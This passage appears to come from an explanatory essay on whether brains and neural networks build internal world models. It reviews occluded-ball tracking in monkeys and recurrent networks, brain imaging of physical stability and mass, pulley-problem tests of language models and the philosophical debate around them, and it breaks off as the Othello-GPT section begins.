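If two observers are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 49 percent of the towers and both wrong on 9 percent, so they will agree on 58 percent by chance. If they actually agree on 79 percent, κ is (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.5.

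After fine-tuning on the true outcomes of small towers, the larger Qwen2-VL model's agreement with people was low (κ = 0.17). Fine-tuning the same model on people's answers, which were often wrong, raised κ to 0.35, and to 0.31 on photographs of real towers. A network can therefore learn part of the human pattern of errors by imitation, without being given a noisy physics engine. However, the agreement disappeared for the pyramids with a red block (κ = −0.01).

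The strongest evidence that people simulate comes from cases where a model's errors, fitted to people's answers to one question, also helped predict their answers to another. Battaglia and colleagues estimated noise from ratings of whether a tower would fall, and the same noise helped predict which way people thought it would fall. A feature-based rule could match either set of answers, but it would have to be fitted separately to each. The corresponding test for a network is to change the question or the scene without retraining, and the language models trained on towers mostly failed it. Their failures are evidence against a general model of blocks that they could use in any task, but they could still have some internal representation of balance.

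## A ball behind a screen: comparing people, monkeys and recurrent networks

When a ball rolls behind a screen, its hidden position determines where it comes out. Rajalingham, Piccato and Jazayeri (2022), in *Recurrent neural networks with explicit representation of dynamic latent variables*, built a video game on this idea and tested people, monkeys and several hundred neural networks on it. They trained some of the networks to keep track of the hidden ball and let others solve the game in any way that worked. This let them test which kind made the same mistakes as people.

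### Two ways to meet the ball

The game resembles Pong. A ball crosses the screen from left to right at constant speed, bouncing at most once off the top or bottom wall. It stays in view for about 1.2 seconds on average, then passes behind a large rectangle for about 0.9 seconds. The player moves a paddle up or down along the right edge and tries to intercept the ball.

One way to play is to track the ball while it is out of sight, updating its height y in short steps of length Δt:

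y(t + Δt) = y(t) + v × Δt

Here v is the ball's vertical speed, which changes sign when the ball reaches a wall. The other way is to compute the end point once, from what the ball did while it was visible:

y_end = y₀ + v × T

where y₀ is the height at which the ball disappears and T is the time it will spend behind the screen. If the answer lies above the top wall, at height H, the player replaces it with 2H − y_end to allow for the bounce. A ball that disappears at height 2, rising 4 units per second, will be at height 6 one second later by either method. But only a player who tracks it will have represented heights 3, 4 and 5 on the way.

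A network could learn a single complicated function that maps the first frames to the end point, without using either formula. Success at the game is therefore not evidence that the network tracks the ball.

### Why the errors matter more than the score

Twelve people played the game, each seeing between 50 and 100 of the 200 ball paths. For each path, the researchers averaged how far above or below the ball the paddle ended up. They could then compare this list of 200 errors with the list from any other player.

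Two players can be equally accurate but make very different errors. Suppose that on three paths one player misses by +1, −1 and +1, and another by −1, +1 and +1. Both miss by 1 on average, but their errors are in opposite directions on two of the three paths. As with the block towers, shared mistakes are better evidence of a shared method than equal accuracy.

All competent players move the paddle roughly to where the ball really goes, so their final paddle positions would be similar whatever method they used. Rajalingham and colleagues therefore removed the part of each player's answers that the true end point could predict, and correlated the remaining errors between players. They also adjusted for random variation between attempts. A score of 1 would mean identical patterns of error, and 0 would mean no relation. A weighted sum of the ball's initial position and velocity accounted for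 less than 5 percent of the variation in the errors, so they were not a simple by-product of the starting conditions.

After several days of practice with a fully visible ball, the two monkeys performed well in their first session with the screen. They trained on 50 of the paths and did just as well on their first attempts at the other 150, so they probably had not memorised a response to each path. Their errors closely matched people's, with a score of 0.89 against a ceiling of 0.95. The researchers estimated the ceiling by comparing the group of 12 with two more people.

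### Networks that track and networks that don't

The networks were recurrent, so each kept an internal state and updated it at every time step from the previous state and the new input. They were very small, with 10 or 20 units in the main set. Each took a sequence of images of the ball as input and produced a paddle position. The researchers varied the type of unit, the form of the input and other details, and trained the networks on up to 212,480 paths, none of them among the 200 test paths. They never trained a network to imitate a person or a monkey.

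The networks also differed in what they were trained to output. The first class gave only the final paddle position. The second also gave the ball's position while it was visible. The third and fourth gave the ball's position throughout, including behind the screen. The third used the same output for the visible and hidden periods, while the fourth used a separate output for each.

To compare all the networks on one scale, the researchers trained a probe on each network's activity and measured how accurately it recovered the hidden ball's position. Networks with more accurate probes tended to make errors more like people's. Probe accuracy accounted for 36 percent of the variation in this resemblance, and for 39 percent of the variation in resemblance to monkeys' errors. How well a network played accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in its resemblance to people, so a network could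 play well without making human-like errors.

Smooth internal activity explains part of the effect of tracking, but not all of it. Learning to follow a smoothly moving ball could make a network's internal activity smooth, which might by itself make its errors more human-like. Rajalingham and colleagues tested this by training extra networks with a penalty on fast or jerky changes in their activity, but no requirement to track the ball. These networks made more human-like errors than networks trained only on the end point, but their errors were less human-like than those of networks that tracked the ball with separate outputs.

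The tracking networks also represented the ball's velocity, which their task did not require them to report. A network needs velocity as well as position to simulate the ball's motion. Probes could read velocity throughout the period when the ball was hidden, and they read it more accurately in networks where the ball's position was also more readable. This is as expected if a network computes the ball's motion from its own internal state, since it receives no useful input once the ball has disappeared.

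### Two problems with the inference

The first problem is that the researchers trained the tracking networks to track the ball, so the experiment can't show that learning to play the game leads a network to build a model of the ball. If anything, it shows the opposite, because networks trained only on the end point learned to play well in some other way. The result is mainly evidence about people and monkeys, whose errors looked more like those of the networks that tracked the ball.

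Even that conclusion needs care, since an additional training task may change a network in many ways. However, having something extra to report is not enough to explain the result. The second class of networks also had to report the ball's position, but only while it was visible, and their errors resembled those of people and monkeys less closely than the errors of networks that tracked the ball throughout.

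The second problem is that similar errors can come from different processes. People and monkeys made larger errors when the ball moved further up or down behind the screen, as if they expected it to stay near the height where they had last seen it. The most human-like networks did too. Rajalingham and colleagues suggest the similarity may come from this shared expectation, which the networks learned from the statistics of their training paths. But a player who computes the end point in one step could have the same expectation.

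A tracker and a one-step player can be hard to tell apart because they can make the same errors. Suppose the tracker underestimates vertical speed by a quarter, while the one-step player computes the correct end point and then moves its answer a quarter of the way back towards the last visible height. If the ball disappears at height 2 and ends at 6, both answer 5. Now put a wall at height 10, and let the ball disappear at 6, moving upwards fast enough to travel another 8 units vertically. It bounces off the wall and ends at 6. The one-step player correctly answers 6, because the end point is the same as the last visible height. The tracker has the ball travel only 6 units, including the bounce, and answers 8. Bounces can distinguish these two players, but a more complicated one-step function could match the tracker on bounces too.

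### Recordings from the frontal cortex

In a later study, *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, Rajalingham, Hansem Sohn and Jazayeri accept that behaviour alone can't clearly distinguish the strategies. They recorded 1,889 neurons in two monkeys playing the game on 79 of the original paths. The neurons were in a region near the top of the frontal lobe known for its role in timing.

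The researchers trained a single probe to read the ball's position from the combined activity of these neurons, and used it at every moment, whether the ball was visible or hidden. Its estimates correlated with the true position at 0.97 horizontally and 0.83 vertically. The vertical correlation is more informative, because the ball always moves to the right, so any signal that tracks elapsed time would help predict its horizontal position. The probe was about as accurate when the ball was hidden as when it was visible.

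Using a single fixed probe was important because the ball's first movements determine its whole path. A brain that only remembered those movements would contain enough information to work out where the ball was at any later time, so a researcher who trained a new probe for each moment could read out the ball's changing position from a memory that never changed. A fixed probe can track the ball only if the activity itself changes as the ball moves.

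Monkeys tend to follow the ball with their eyes and move the paddle towards its destination, so the neurons might have been responding to these movements. After statistical corrections for eye movements, hand movements and elapsed time, the correlation with the ball's position stayed above 0.6.

The researchers then compared the monkeys' neurons with the four classes of network. They couldn't match individual neurons to individual units, so they compared the overall structure of the activity. For the monkeys and for each network, they measured how different the activity was between every pair of moments across all the paths, then correlated the monkeys' differences with the network's. A high correlation means that moments with similar activity in the monkeys also have similar activity in the network.

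Both classes of network that tracked the hidden ball resembled the neurons more closely than both classes that didn't. Across all the networks, how well the hidden ball could be read out accounted for 52 percent of the variation in likeness to the neurons, while skill at the game accounted for 24 percent. Skill can't explain the tracking networks' advantage, because they played worse. They missed by 2.0 to 2.3 degrees of visual angle on average, compared with 1.7 for networks trained only on the end point and about 0.8 and 1.0 for the two monkeys.

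These recordings also help with the objection about training. Among the networks trained only on the end point, those from which the hidden ball's position could be read more accurately tended to be more like the monkeys' neurons (R² = 0.31). This relation is weaker than in the full set of networks, but it can't come from training them to track the ball. The researchers also built all the networks before they collected the recordings, so they couldn't have adjusted the networks to fit the data.

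One result doesn't fit pure tracking. From about 250 milliseconds after the ball started to move, a probe could predict from the monkeys' neural activity where the ball would end up, and the errors in this early prediction correlated with the monkeys' misses. None of the networks had such an early signal. The researchers interpret it cautiously, because much of it could come from neurons that represent the ball's initial position and velocity, which together determine the end point. They suggest that the brain may make a quick estimate first and then refine it by tracking, which would mean that it uses both strategies.

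### Networks that had never seen the game

Networks never trained on the game would provide a stronger answer to the objection about training. Nayebi, Rajalingham and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Foundations of Mental Simulation*, compared many such networks against the same recordings. Most had two parts. The first turned each video frame into a compact internal description, and the second learned to predict the next description from earlier ones, using simulated videos of objects falling, rolling and colliding. The researchers then showed each network the visible part of a path and let it run forward on its own while the ball was behind the screen.

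To score a network, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of its activations to each neuron's activity and tested the fit on paths they had held back. The best networks ran the scene forward using descriptions learned from large collections of first-person video, and scored between 46 and 49 percent. Without the part that ran the scene forward, the same descriptions scored only 19 and 25 percent. The ball's true position scored 51 percent, only slightly more than the best networks, and its true position and velocity together scored 61 percent.

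Probes could read the ball's position from the best of these networks nearly as well as from the monkeys' neurons, although nobody had trained the networks to report it. But the networks had learned to predict, so this result doesn't show that forward models arise in networks trained for something else. Learning to predict wasn't always enough, either. Networks trained to predict every pixel of the next frame scored at most 25 percent, and one of them, FitVid, predicted that the ball would stay still. Yet these pixel-predicting networks were the best at judging whether objects would touch in new videos of the kind they had trained on. Nayebi and colleagues found no reliable relation between success on those videos and success at following the hidden ball.

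### Mass and stability in the human brain

Researchers can't usually record from single neurons in people, so most human studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen across many small volumes of brain tissue. Researchers can then use a classifier, a probe that sorts patterns into categories, to try to identify what a person was looking at from the pattern of activity. Much of this work concerns a set of regions in the parietal and frontal lobes that respond more strongly when people judge which way a block tower will fall than when they judge the colours of its blocks. Researchers call these brain regions the physics network.

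In *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain*, Schwettmann, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher (2019) looked for brain activity that represents an object's mass. Six people watched videos of objects that looked the same but weighed either 45 or 90 grams. The objects splashed into water, fell onto a pillow, or sat in front of a hairdryer. The researchers trained a classifier on brain activity from two of these situations and tested it on the third. It distinguished heavy objects from light ones with 64 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

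As with the cushions in the seesaw example, changing the situation helps to rule out cues other than mass. Heavy objects make bigger splashes and deeper dents, so a classifier trained on water and pillows might be detecting the amount of movement. But a hairdryer moves light objects and not heavy ones, so a classifier that relied on movement would get the answers backwards.

People in this first experiment had to say whether each object was light or heavy, so the classifier might have detected their answer. To test this, six other people watched the same videos and, in some trials, judged only the object's colour. The classifier still identified mass 61 percent of the time in those trials. In a third experiment, 20 people watched blocks slide down a ramp and predicted how far they would knock a small puck. The researchers chose blocks of aluminium, cardboard, lego and cork so that mass would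 not correlate with friction or material. The classifier's accuracy on new materials was 60 percent.

These scores are modest, and several barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The classifier distinguished only two categories, heavy and light, so the experiments don't show that the brain represents mass as a numerical quantity. The consistency is more impressive, since classification was better than chance in 31 of the 32 participants across the three experiments.

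*Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain* shows most clearly why transfer to new scenes is a better test than reading a property within one kind of scene. R. T. Pramod and colleagues showed 13 people photographs of objects and photographs of people, both in stable or precarious positions. Within each kind of photograph, stable and unstable scenes produced different activity in both the physics network and a part of the visual system that specialises in recognising objects. By this measure, both regions contained information about stability.

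In the physics network, a photograph of an unstable object produced activity more like that for an unstable person than that for a stable person. The object-recognition region showed no such relation. Its activity probably reflected visual features that happened to go with instability in one set of pictures, such as a particular kind of tilt. The code for stability didn't carry over to photographs of people in danger from animals, which suggests that it wasn't a code for danger.

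ResNet-50, an artificial network trained to recognise objects, behaved like the object-recognition region. Classifiers trained on its activations judged stability correctly 60 percent of the time for block towers, 75 percent for objects and 71 percent for people. When the researchers trained a classifier on one kind of picture and tested it on another, its accuracy was close to chance. Testing only one kind of picture might have led a researcher to conclude that the network represented stability. The failure is little evidence of what such a network could learn, because nobody had trained it on stability. The researchers leave open whether training on many natural scenes would produce a more general code.

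Transfer from objects to people still doesn't establish simulation, because a general signal that something is about to move would also transfer, without any model of how it would fall. Pramod and colleagues did find that the physics network was more active overall for unstable scenes, where a simulation would have more to compute, but they call this preliminary evidence.

### Collisions that have not happened yet

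A more direct test checks whether the brain represents a future event in the same way as a present one. Pramod, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher (2024), in *Unlike Brains, Pre-trained CNNs do not Encode Current or Predicted Object Contact*, describe videos made for this purpose. In some, a rolling or thrown object visibly hits or misses another object. Others end before the outcome, but it is easy to predict. Kanwisher (2025), in *Keynote Lecture*, reports that brain activity during visible collisions can be used to identify predicted ones. This is stronger evidence than a classifier trained directly on predictions could provide, because it suggests that when people predict a collision, their brains enter something like the state they would be in if it had already happened.

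The same test on two artificial networks, one trained to recognise objects and the other actions, gave results between 46 and 53 percent, about what guessing would give. Neither network had learned to predict what happens next, so they are a weak comparison for a brain that has learned to do so.

Bougou, Pramod and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex*, took much finer measurements using electrodes in the parietal cortex of a paralysed man. He watched 48 short videos in which a cylinder rolled towards a bowl or a cube flew towards a mug, and the object either hit its target or missed. The recorded activity differed between hits and misses as early as 600 milliseconds before contact. A classifier trained on rolling objects also worked on thrown ones from 300 milliseconds before contact, and one trained on thrown objects worked on rolling ones from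 400 milliseconds before.

Bougou and colleagues divided the neurons by whether they had responded more to physical tasks or to comparison tasks in earlier experiments. Both groups distinguished hits from misses within one kind of video. Here too, the difference appeared in transfer, with only the physical-task group distinguishing hits from misses across the two kinds.

Yet an object that is about to hit a mug is already heading towards it, so neurons that detect whether one object is on course for another would produce the same results in both kinds of video, without simulating the positions in between. Bougou and colleagues list step-by-step simulation as an open question. The monkey recordings are better evidence of this, because they tracked the ball through its intermediate positions while it was hidden.

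It is also unclear how specialised these regions are. The physics network overlaps with regions that become active in many kinds of difficult task, so its activity might reflect general mental effort. Bougou and colleagues argue against this because their colour task was as hard as their physical one but produced a weaker response. In a preregistered study of 20 people, Pramod, Hutchinson and Kanwisher (2025), in *Intuitive physical and domain-general reasoning are dissociable in the human brain*, measured the overlap directly and concluded that the two sets of regions can be separated. Early visual areas may also take part. *Inferring occluded projectile motion changes connectivity within a visuo-fronto-parietal network* cites evidence that these areas represent inferred events much as they represent seen ones, so people may partly picture the hidden motion.

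None of these experiments changed the activity that the researchers measured, so a brain could carry a signal that tracks the hidden ball while some other process moves the paddle. Bougou and colleagues note that damage to the parietal lobe tends to impair mechanical problem solving, but such damage affects many things at once. *Intuitive physical reasoning in brains, minds, and machines*, a symposium abstract from the Vision Sciences Society, still lists whether these regions are necessary for physical reasoning among the main open questions. An experiment could test this by shifting the represented position of the ball upwards, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the paddle follows. This is very hard in a brain, but in an artificial network it only requires editing activations.

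## Pulley problems given to language models

Researchers usually can't read or edit the activations of commercial language models, so some have tested the models with methods that psychologists developed for people. Robertson and Wolff (2025) did this with pulley problems in *LLM world models are mental*. Pulleys suit the purpose because what a pulley system does depends on how its parts are connected as well as which parts it has.

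### How people follow the rope

In 1992 the psychologist Mary Hegarty showed people still diagrams of pulley systems and asked how particular parts would move. According to *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (2015), the systems had three pulleys, one or two ropes and a weight. In a real system, pulling the rope moves every part at once. If people pictured the whole system moving, they should need about the same time to judge any pulley.

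Hegarty reports in *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* (2004) that people took longest to judge the lower pulley, less time for the middle one and least for the upper one, which is closest to the hand pulling the rope. When they judged the middle pulley, they looked at it and at the parts between it and the hand, but not at the parts further along. Hegarty concluded that people start with the pull on the rope and work out its effects one part at a time, following the causal chain.

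Other experiments suggest that this process is spatial. Keeping a visual pattern in memory interfered with mechanical reasoning more than keeping words in memory did. But Hegarty, like the defenders of the physics engine, accepts that people also use rules and analogies.

Response times and eye movements gave Hegarty evidence about the steps between question and answer. Robertson and Wolff had only the models' answers and written explanations, so they had to rely more on the design of their questions to infer those steps.

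### What counting pulleys gets right and wrong

The mechanical advantage of a pulley system is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. Suppose a rope runs from the ceiling down under a moving pulley, back up over a second pulley fixed to the ceiling, and down to someone's hand. A weight of 100 newtons hangs from the moving pulley on a short rope of its own. Two stretches of the long rope hold the moving pulley up, and without friction the tension T is the same in both:

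2T = 100, so T = 50 newtons

The person pulls with 50 newtons to lift a 100-newton weight, so the mechanical advantage is 2. To raise the weight by one metre, they must pull two metres of rope.

This system has two pulleys, so someone who just counted them would also answer 2. Counting gives the right answer for some larger systems too, such as a common hoist with two pulleys above and two below, which has a mechanical advantage of 4.

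If the free end of the rope passes over another ceiling pulley, so that the person can pull from further away, the new pulley changes only the direction of the pull. The mechanical advantage is still 2, but counting the pulleys gives 3.

Three pulleys can also give a mechanical advantage greater than 3. This happens if the rope under the weight's pulley ends at a second moving pulley instead of going over the ceiling pulley. A new rope then runs from the ceiling, under the second moving pulley, over the ceiling pulley and down to the hand. The first rope still carries 50 newtons, which is now the load on the second moving pulley. The new rope carries only 25 newtons, so the mechanical advantage is 4. Working this out requires following the force from part to part, much as Hegarty's participants followed the motion.

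In a final variant of the original system, the weight's short rope is tied to the ceiling instead of to the moving pulley. The parts are the same and counting still gives 2, but pulling the long rope only raises an empty pulley.

### Three experiments with diagrams written in code

Robertson and Wolff drew their systems in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams from typed instructions. The models were given only the code and had to interpret it without running it. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, mostly in early 2024. They tested the newest model, GPT-4o, in May 2025.

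In the first experiment, the researchers asked the models for the mechanical advantage of pulley systems. They used two basic systems for each value from 1 to 5, and made three versions of each with different numbers of pulleys that only redirected the rope. They also varied the ceiling height, pulley size and rope thickness, which gave 810 diagrams. Each model received every diagram five times, for 4,050 trials per model. Extra code drew stray parts that belonged to no system, and the researchers instructed the models to ignore them.

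In the second experiment, the researchers showed the models two pulley systems and asked which had the greater mechanical advantage. One system worked, and the other had the same number of pulleys, weights, human figures and lines of code, but with its parts in random positions. The researchers didn't tell the models that one system was broken. They used 30 pairs and showed each one five times.

The third experiment replaced the jumbled systems with ones that looked properly connected but passed no force to the weight, as in the last example above. The researchers tested only GPT-4o and Claude, because fixed versions of the other two models were no longer available. They gave each model 30 pairs ten times, with the working system on the left in half of the trials.

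The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Exact mechanical advantage | Working or jumbled | Working or connected but broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.1 | 71.3 | 55.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.7 | 92.0 | 46.3 |
| GPT-4 | 23.4 | 80.1 | not tested |
| GPT-4 with vision | 23.1 | 79.2 | not tested |
| *Chance* | *20* | *50* | *50* |

The models scored barely above chance in the first experiment, but they tended to give higher estimates for systems with a greater mechanical advantage. The true value accounted for between 4 percent (GPT-4 with vision) and 42 percent (GPT-4o) of the variation in a model's average answers.

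To find out why, Robertson and Wolff used a regression, which estimates how much each feature of a diagram predicts a model's answer when the other features stay the same. The number of pulleys was the strongest predictor for every model. With that number included, a higher true mechanical advantage predicted higher estimates only for GPT-4o, with a coefficient of 0.135, compared with 0.464 for the number of pulleys. The researchers concluded that the models mostly approximated the answer by counting pulleys. The three GPT models' estimates also rose slightly with the number of ropes supporting the load, which is a better guide to mechanical advantage than the number of pulleys.

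### What each comparison rules out

The thickness of the rope and the height of the ceiling had no detectable effect on the models' estimates, and the size of the pulleys had at most a small one. This rules out explanations based on those features, but a model that counted pulleys would ignore them too. It is also unclear how well the models ignored the stray parts, because the researchers left stray pulleys out of the count in the regression and didn't compare it with a count that included them.

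Counting pulleys can't explain the results of the second experiment, because both systems in a pair had the same number. The working system's position can't explain the results either, although it did help Claude. The working system was on the right in 110 of Claude's 150 trials, so always answering "right" would have scored 73 percent. Averaging Claude's accuracy for the two sides removes this advantage and gives 87 percent.

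The models must therefore have responded to something about the layout, but it could have been something superficial. In the code for a working system, ropes begin and end at pulleys and weights, so many coordinates match or line up. A model could have favoured the tidier diagram without working out what would happen when someone pulled the rope.

The third experiment was designed to test this, and accuracy fell close to chance. GPT-4o scored 55.3 percent, a small but statistically significant improvement on guessing. But if it could identify the working system in some pairs, it should have done well on those pairs whichever side that system was on. Its scores for the two placements had a correlation of −0.28, not reliably different from zero, so Robertson and Wolff treated the small advantage as an accident.

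The results are consistent with the language models counting pulleys and detecting disorder. They are evidence that the networks lack an internal model of how force travels through the system, or at least one they could use on this kind of input. But pulley systems are hard to understand from TikZ code, and the experiments did not test people on the code. A language model might have an internal model of how pulleys transmit force and still misread the coordinates. Asking the language models which pulleys each rope touched would have helped to show whether they misread the code or lacked a model of the forces.

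Models also struggle with pulley problems presented as pictures. In *Probing Mechanical Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave 26 models 155 questions about images of stools, gears, pulleys and other mechanical systems. On the pulley questions, people scored nearly 90 percent and the models averaged about 50 percent. In one example, a model failed to identify that a moving pulley takes less effort than a fixed one. The largest models did much better, which Sun and colleagues think may reflect how often simple pulleys appear in teaching materials. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the researchers rewrote questions that too few of their nine human participants could answer within 90 seconds.

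### Can answers reveal a model in the weights?

Robertson and Wolff first drew a stronger conclusion. In *LLMs have "mental" models* (2025), a conference abstract covering only the first two experiments, they took the results as evidence that networks may construct latent world models. They based part of the argument on the models' explanations. When a model correctly chose the working system over the jumbled one, it often justified the choice with false claims. GPT-4 once wrote that the working system had more pulleys, when both had three. Robertson and Wolff suggested that the models had some knowledge of the systems that their explanations didn't express.

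A mismatch between answer and explanation suggests that something other than the stated reason produced the answer, but it doesn't show what. The source could be an internal model of the pulleys, or it could be a preference for tidy diagrams, which would also be stored in the weights, affect the answer, and might be missing from the explanation. To tell these apart, a test has to show whether the network's method represents how the parts act on one another. Showing that the method relies on word statistics wouldn't rule out an internal model, because any method the network uses, good or bad, works by changing the probabilities of words.

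The longer paper is more cautious. It says the third experiment makes "coarse heuristics or shallow cues" a more likely explanation of the earlier successes, and that outputs alone can't show how far the models reason over an internal model. That seems right, because different methods can produce the same answers, as with the seesaw network.

### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

In *From task structures to world models* (2023), the psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul describe systems that succeed at many tasks without clearly having a world model. They credit language models with *instrumental knowledge*, which a system has because of what it can do. Giving mostly true and relevant answers across a wide range of tasks is enough. *Worldly knowledge* also requires grasping facts by using a world model, which they define as a representation that preserves the causal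 structure of real things and processes.

They suggest that instrumental knowledge comes from learning to recognise what kind of task a text involves. For example, a summary usually follows "TL;DR", so a network that recognises the task can predict the next words better. Machine translation may work mostly this way, with little reference to the physical world.

Yildirim and Paul's main example is a question about balance. When asked whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, GPT-4 correctly chose the ball on the box ten times out of ten. When they replaced the words with "sphere" and "cube", it gave the wrong answer eight times out of ten. Both questions describe the same physical situation, so a world model should have given the same answer. They suggest that GPT-4 may have compared how plausible the phrases sounded, which works less well for less common phrases.

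In the question about balance, changing "ball" to "sphere" doesn't affect the physics, so the answer should stay the same. In the broken pulley problems, tying the weight to the ceiling changes the physics but hardly anything else, so the answer should change. A system that used a world model would pass both kinds of test, and these models failed one of each. This is only an illustration, however, because it relies on a single question asked twenty times.

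Yildirim and Paul allow that language models could have more than instrumental knowledge. A network has too few weights to memorise all its training text, so it has to compress the text, and one efficient way to do this would be to represent the processes that the text describes. They admit that this idea takes "a leap of faith" for ordinary language, although they find support in small networks trained on board games. Evidence from language models was weaker. In one study, distances between colour words in the networks had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the distances people perceive between the colours.

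They expect networks to balance the usefulness of a detailed world model for common tasks against the resources it requires. A network might learn a rough model that is good enough for most texts but fails on questions that need more precision. The pulley results fit this idea, because counting pulleys takes little computation and often gives a roughly correct answer. But success on the broken pulleys would have fitted it too, since one could then say that the training texts had required a more detailed model. To test the idea, someone would have to estimate in advance how much detail those texts require.

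Goddu, Noë and Thompson reject the whole approach in their 2024 reply, *LLMs don't know anything*. They argue that a language model is a tool, like a map or an abacus, and that only the people who make and use such tools have knowledge.

This may be a good reason not to say that a language model *knows* anything about pulleys, but it doesn't settle whether the network contains a generative model. Craik used Kelvin's tide predictor as an example of a model, even though the machine knew nothing.

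Goddu and colleagues also argue in their reply that no amount of prediction can lead to an understanding of causes, which people develop by acting and seeing what difference their actions make. Someone who watched a light on a wall turn green, yellow and red, over and over, could learn to predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the pattern, or what would change it. They add that "instrumental knowledge" normally refers to what is learned by acting, so Yildirim and Paul have given the term nearly the opposite meaning.

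The example shows that good prediction doesn't require a causal model. It is weaker support for the claim that prediction can never produce one, because a language model's training text, unlike a row of coloured lights, includes countless reports of what people did and what happened as a result. Someone who reads that a rope went slack after the pulley broke has learned something about an intervention without touching the pulley. Only tests can show whether networks turn such reports into a usable causal model.

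Melanie Mitchell's survey of the debate concluded in early 2025 that there was no strong evidence for abstract world models in large language models. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* reports that language researchers split almost evenly in 2022 on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Some critics think that language models mostly retrieve and adapt passages from their training data. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* takes more seriously the possibility that the models use huge collections of narrow rules, or "bags of heuristics", which can look like a world model until they are applied to a sufficiently new case.

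Mitchell also suggests that people might differ because their memory and processing speed are limited, so they may have to form compact models instead of storing many separate rules. Large networks can store far more rules and may have less need for compact models. This challenges Yildirim and Paul's argument from compression, because a network too small to memorise its training text may still have room for thousands of rules, such as one about counting pulleys and another about tidy diagrams. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe how the wider dispute has continued in *The Philosophy of Language Models*.

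### Simulation on paper and in code

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the pulley experiments with 2026 models, so the scores above apply only to the four older models. The closest recent test covers other mechanisms. In *MechReasoner*, Gusicuma and Freitas (2026) gave nine models 1,120 problems about electrical, thermal and moving systems. Each problem described the parts of a system, their connections and the laws they obey. The models had to work out, for example, which states were possible or whether one event must lead to another.

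GPT-5.5 got 60.9 percent of the problems completely right, compared with 32.2 percent for o3 and 5.2 percent for GPT-4.1. Its score fell from 76.1 percent on the simplest problems to 38.0 percent on the most complex. It scored lowest, 23.1 percent, when asked whether an effect must follow, partly because one mistake made a whole answer wrong. It got 65.6 percent of the individual judgements right, compared with the 50 percent it would have got by always giving the same answer.

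A conventional program that read the same text and applied the laws solved every problem, so the descriptions contained everything needed. But GPT-5.5's decline doesn't show that it used heuristics, because a system that simulates a mechanism step by step and makes an occasional mistake will also do worse on longer problems. Gusicuma and Freitas also warn that a correct answer doesn't establish that the network computed it by following the mechanism.

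Another complication is that many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Tufino (2026) found that GPT-5.2 scored 73 percent on a test of physics concepts without such reasoning and 85 to 86 percent with it. The network takes its own text as input, so the text can serve as its working memory. For the system with two moving pulleys, it might write that the first rope carries 50 newtons, then use that line to work out that the second carries 25. Each step needs only a simple rule about one pulley. The whole chain of forces is in the text, and may never exist as a single state inside the network.

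This resembles the way Hegarty's participants worked through a diagram one part at a time, and it can reasonably be called a kind of simulation, but one that belongs to the network and its notes together. The notes also have to affect the answer, which a researcher could test by changing the 50 to 60 halfway through and checking whether the next line becomes 30. This is much like an activation edit, except that it changes the text. The false explanations in the pulley experiments show that a model's written reasons may not account for its answer.

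A model can also hand the simulation to a computer program. Gusicuma and Freitas describe an earlier system, Mind's Eye, that turned a question into code for a physics simulator and gave the result to a language model as a hint. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) gives an example from a physics contest, where the task is to find how far the end of a rope moves in a system of pulleys and springs when the block hanging from it doubles in mass. Language models failed to simulate the system when they wrote the simulator code from scratch, but succeeded when they could add new parts, such as a moving pulley with two branches of rope, to a language the researchers had built for describing physical scenes.

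*From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) proposes the most explicit version of this division of labour: a language model should translate sentences into a program, and the program should do the reasoning. In one example, a red object and a blue one sit on a table. The program randomly chooses their shapes and masses and the force of a push, then uses a small physics engine to simulate the result. If someone says that the blue ball is not very heavy, the language model translates this into a limit on its mass, and the program keeps only the simulated scenes that satisfy it. The language model also translates a question about how fast the blue ball will move after a collision into a calculation over those scenes.

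This program is a generative model of latent causes. The mass of the blue ball is a named variable that anyone can read or change, so finding it doesn't require a probe. But Wong and colleagues wrote the physics engine, so the language model didn't discover that mass affects collisions. They offered the example to illustrate their proposal and didn't measure how well it works.

They also explore having language models write new world models from descriptions, which requires more of the network. A model that writes a correct pulley simulator without such help has to specify that tension passes along the rope and that a weight tied to the ceiling won't move. Its parameters must then contain some knowledge of what affects what, or at least of how people write such programs. The network need not be able to carry out the simulation itself, just as an engineer can write a program to predict the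 tides without calculating them in their head.

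## The board inside a network trained on Othello moves

The pulley experiments could only record language models' answers. To learn how a network reaches its answers, many researchers have studied a much smaller network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. They can read and edit all of its activations, and they know the hidden state exactly because it is the position on the board.

### A list of moves and nothing else

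In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs change colour. Suppose C3 holds a black disc, C4 holds a white one and C5 is empty. Black may play C5, which turns C4 black. If C4 had already been black, these two discs would not make C5 a legal move for Black.

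In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT only to predict the next move in a game from a list of the previous moves. Each entry named the square where a player had put a disc, but not the disc's colour or which other discs had changed colour. The network started with no information about which squares were next to each other. They trained the main version on 20 million games of random legal moves, so it could learn which moves were legal but not which were good.

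The board is a latent state because it determines which moves are legal and the network never receives it as input. The list of moves fully determines the board, whereas the masses on the seesaw stayed uncertain after the beam had tipped. A short program could compute the board from the moves, but it was an open question whether a network trained only to predict moves would also compute it.

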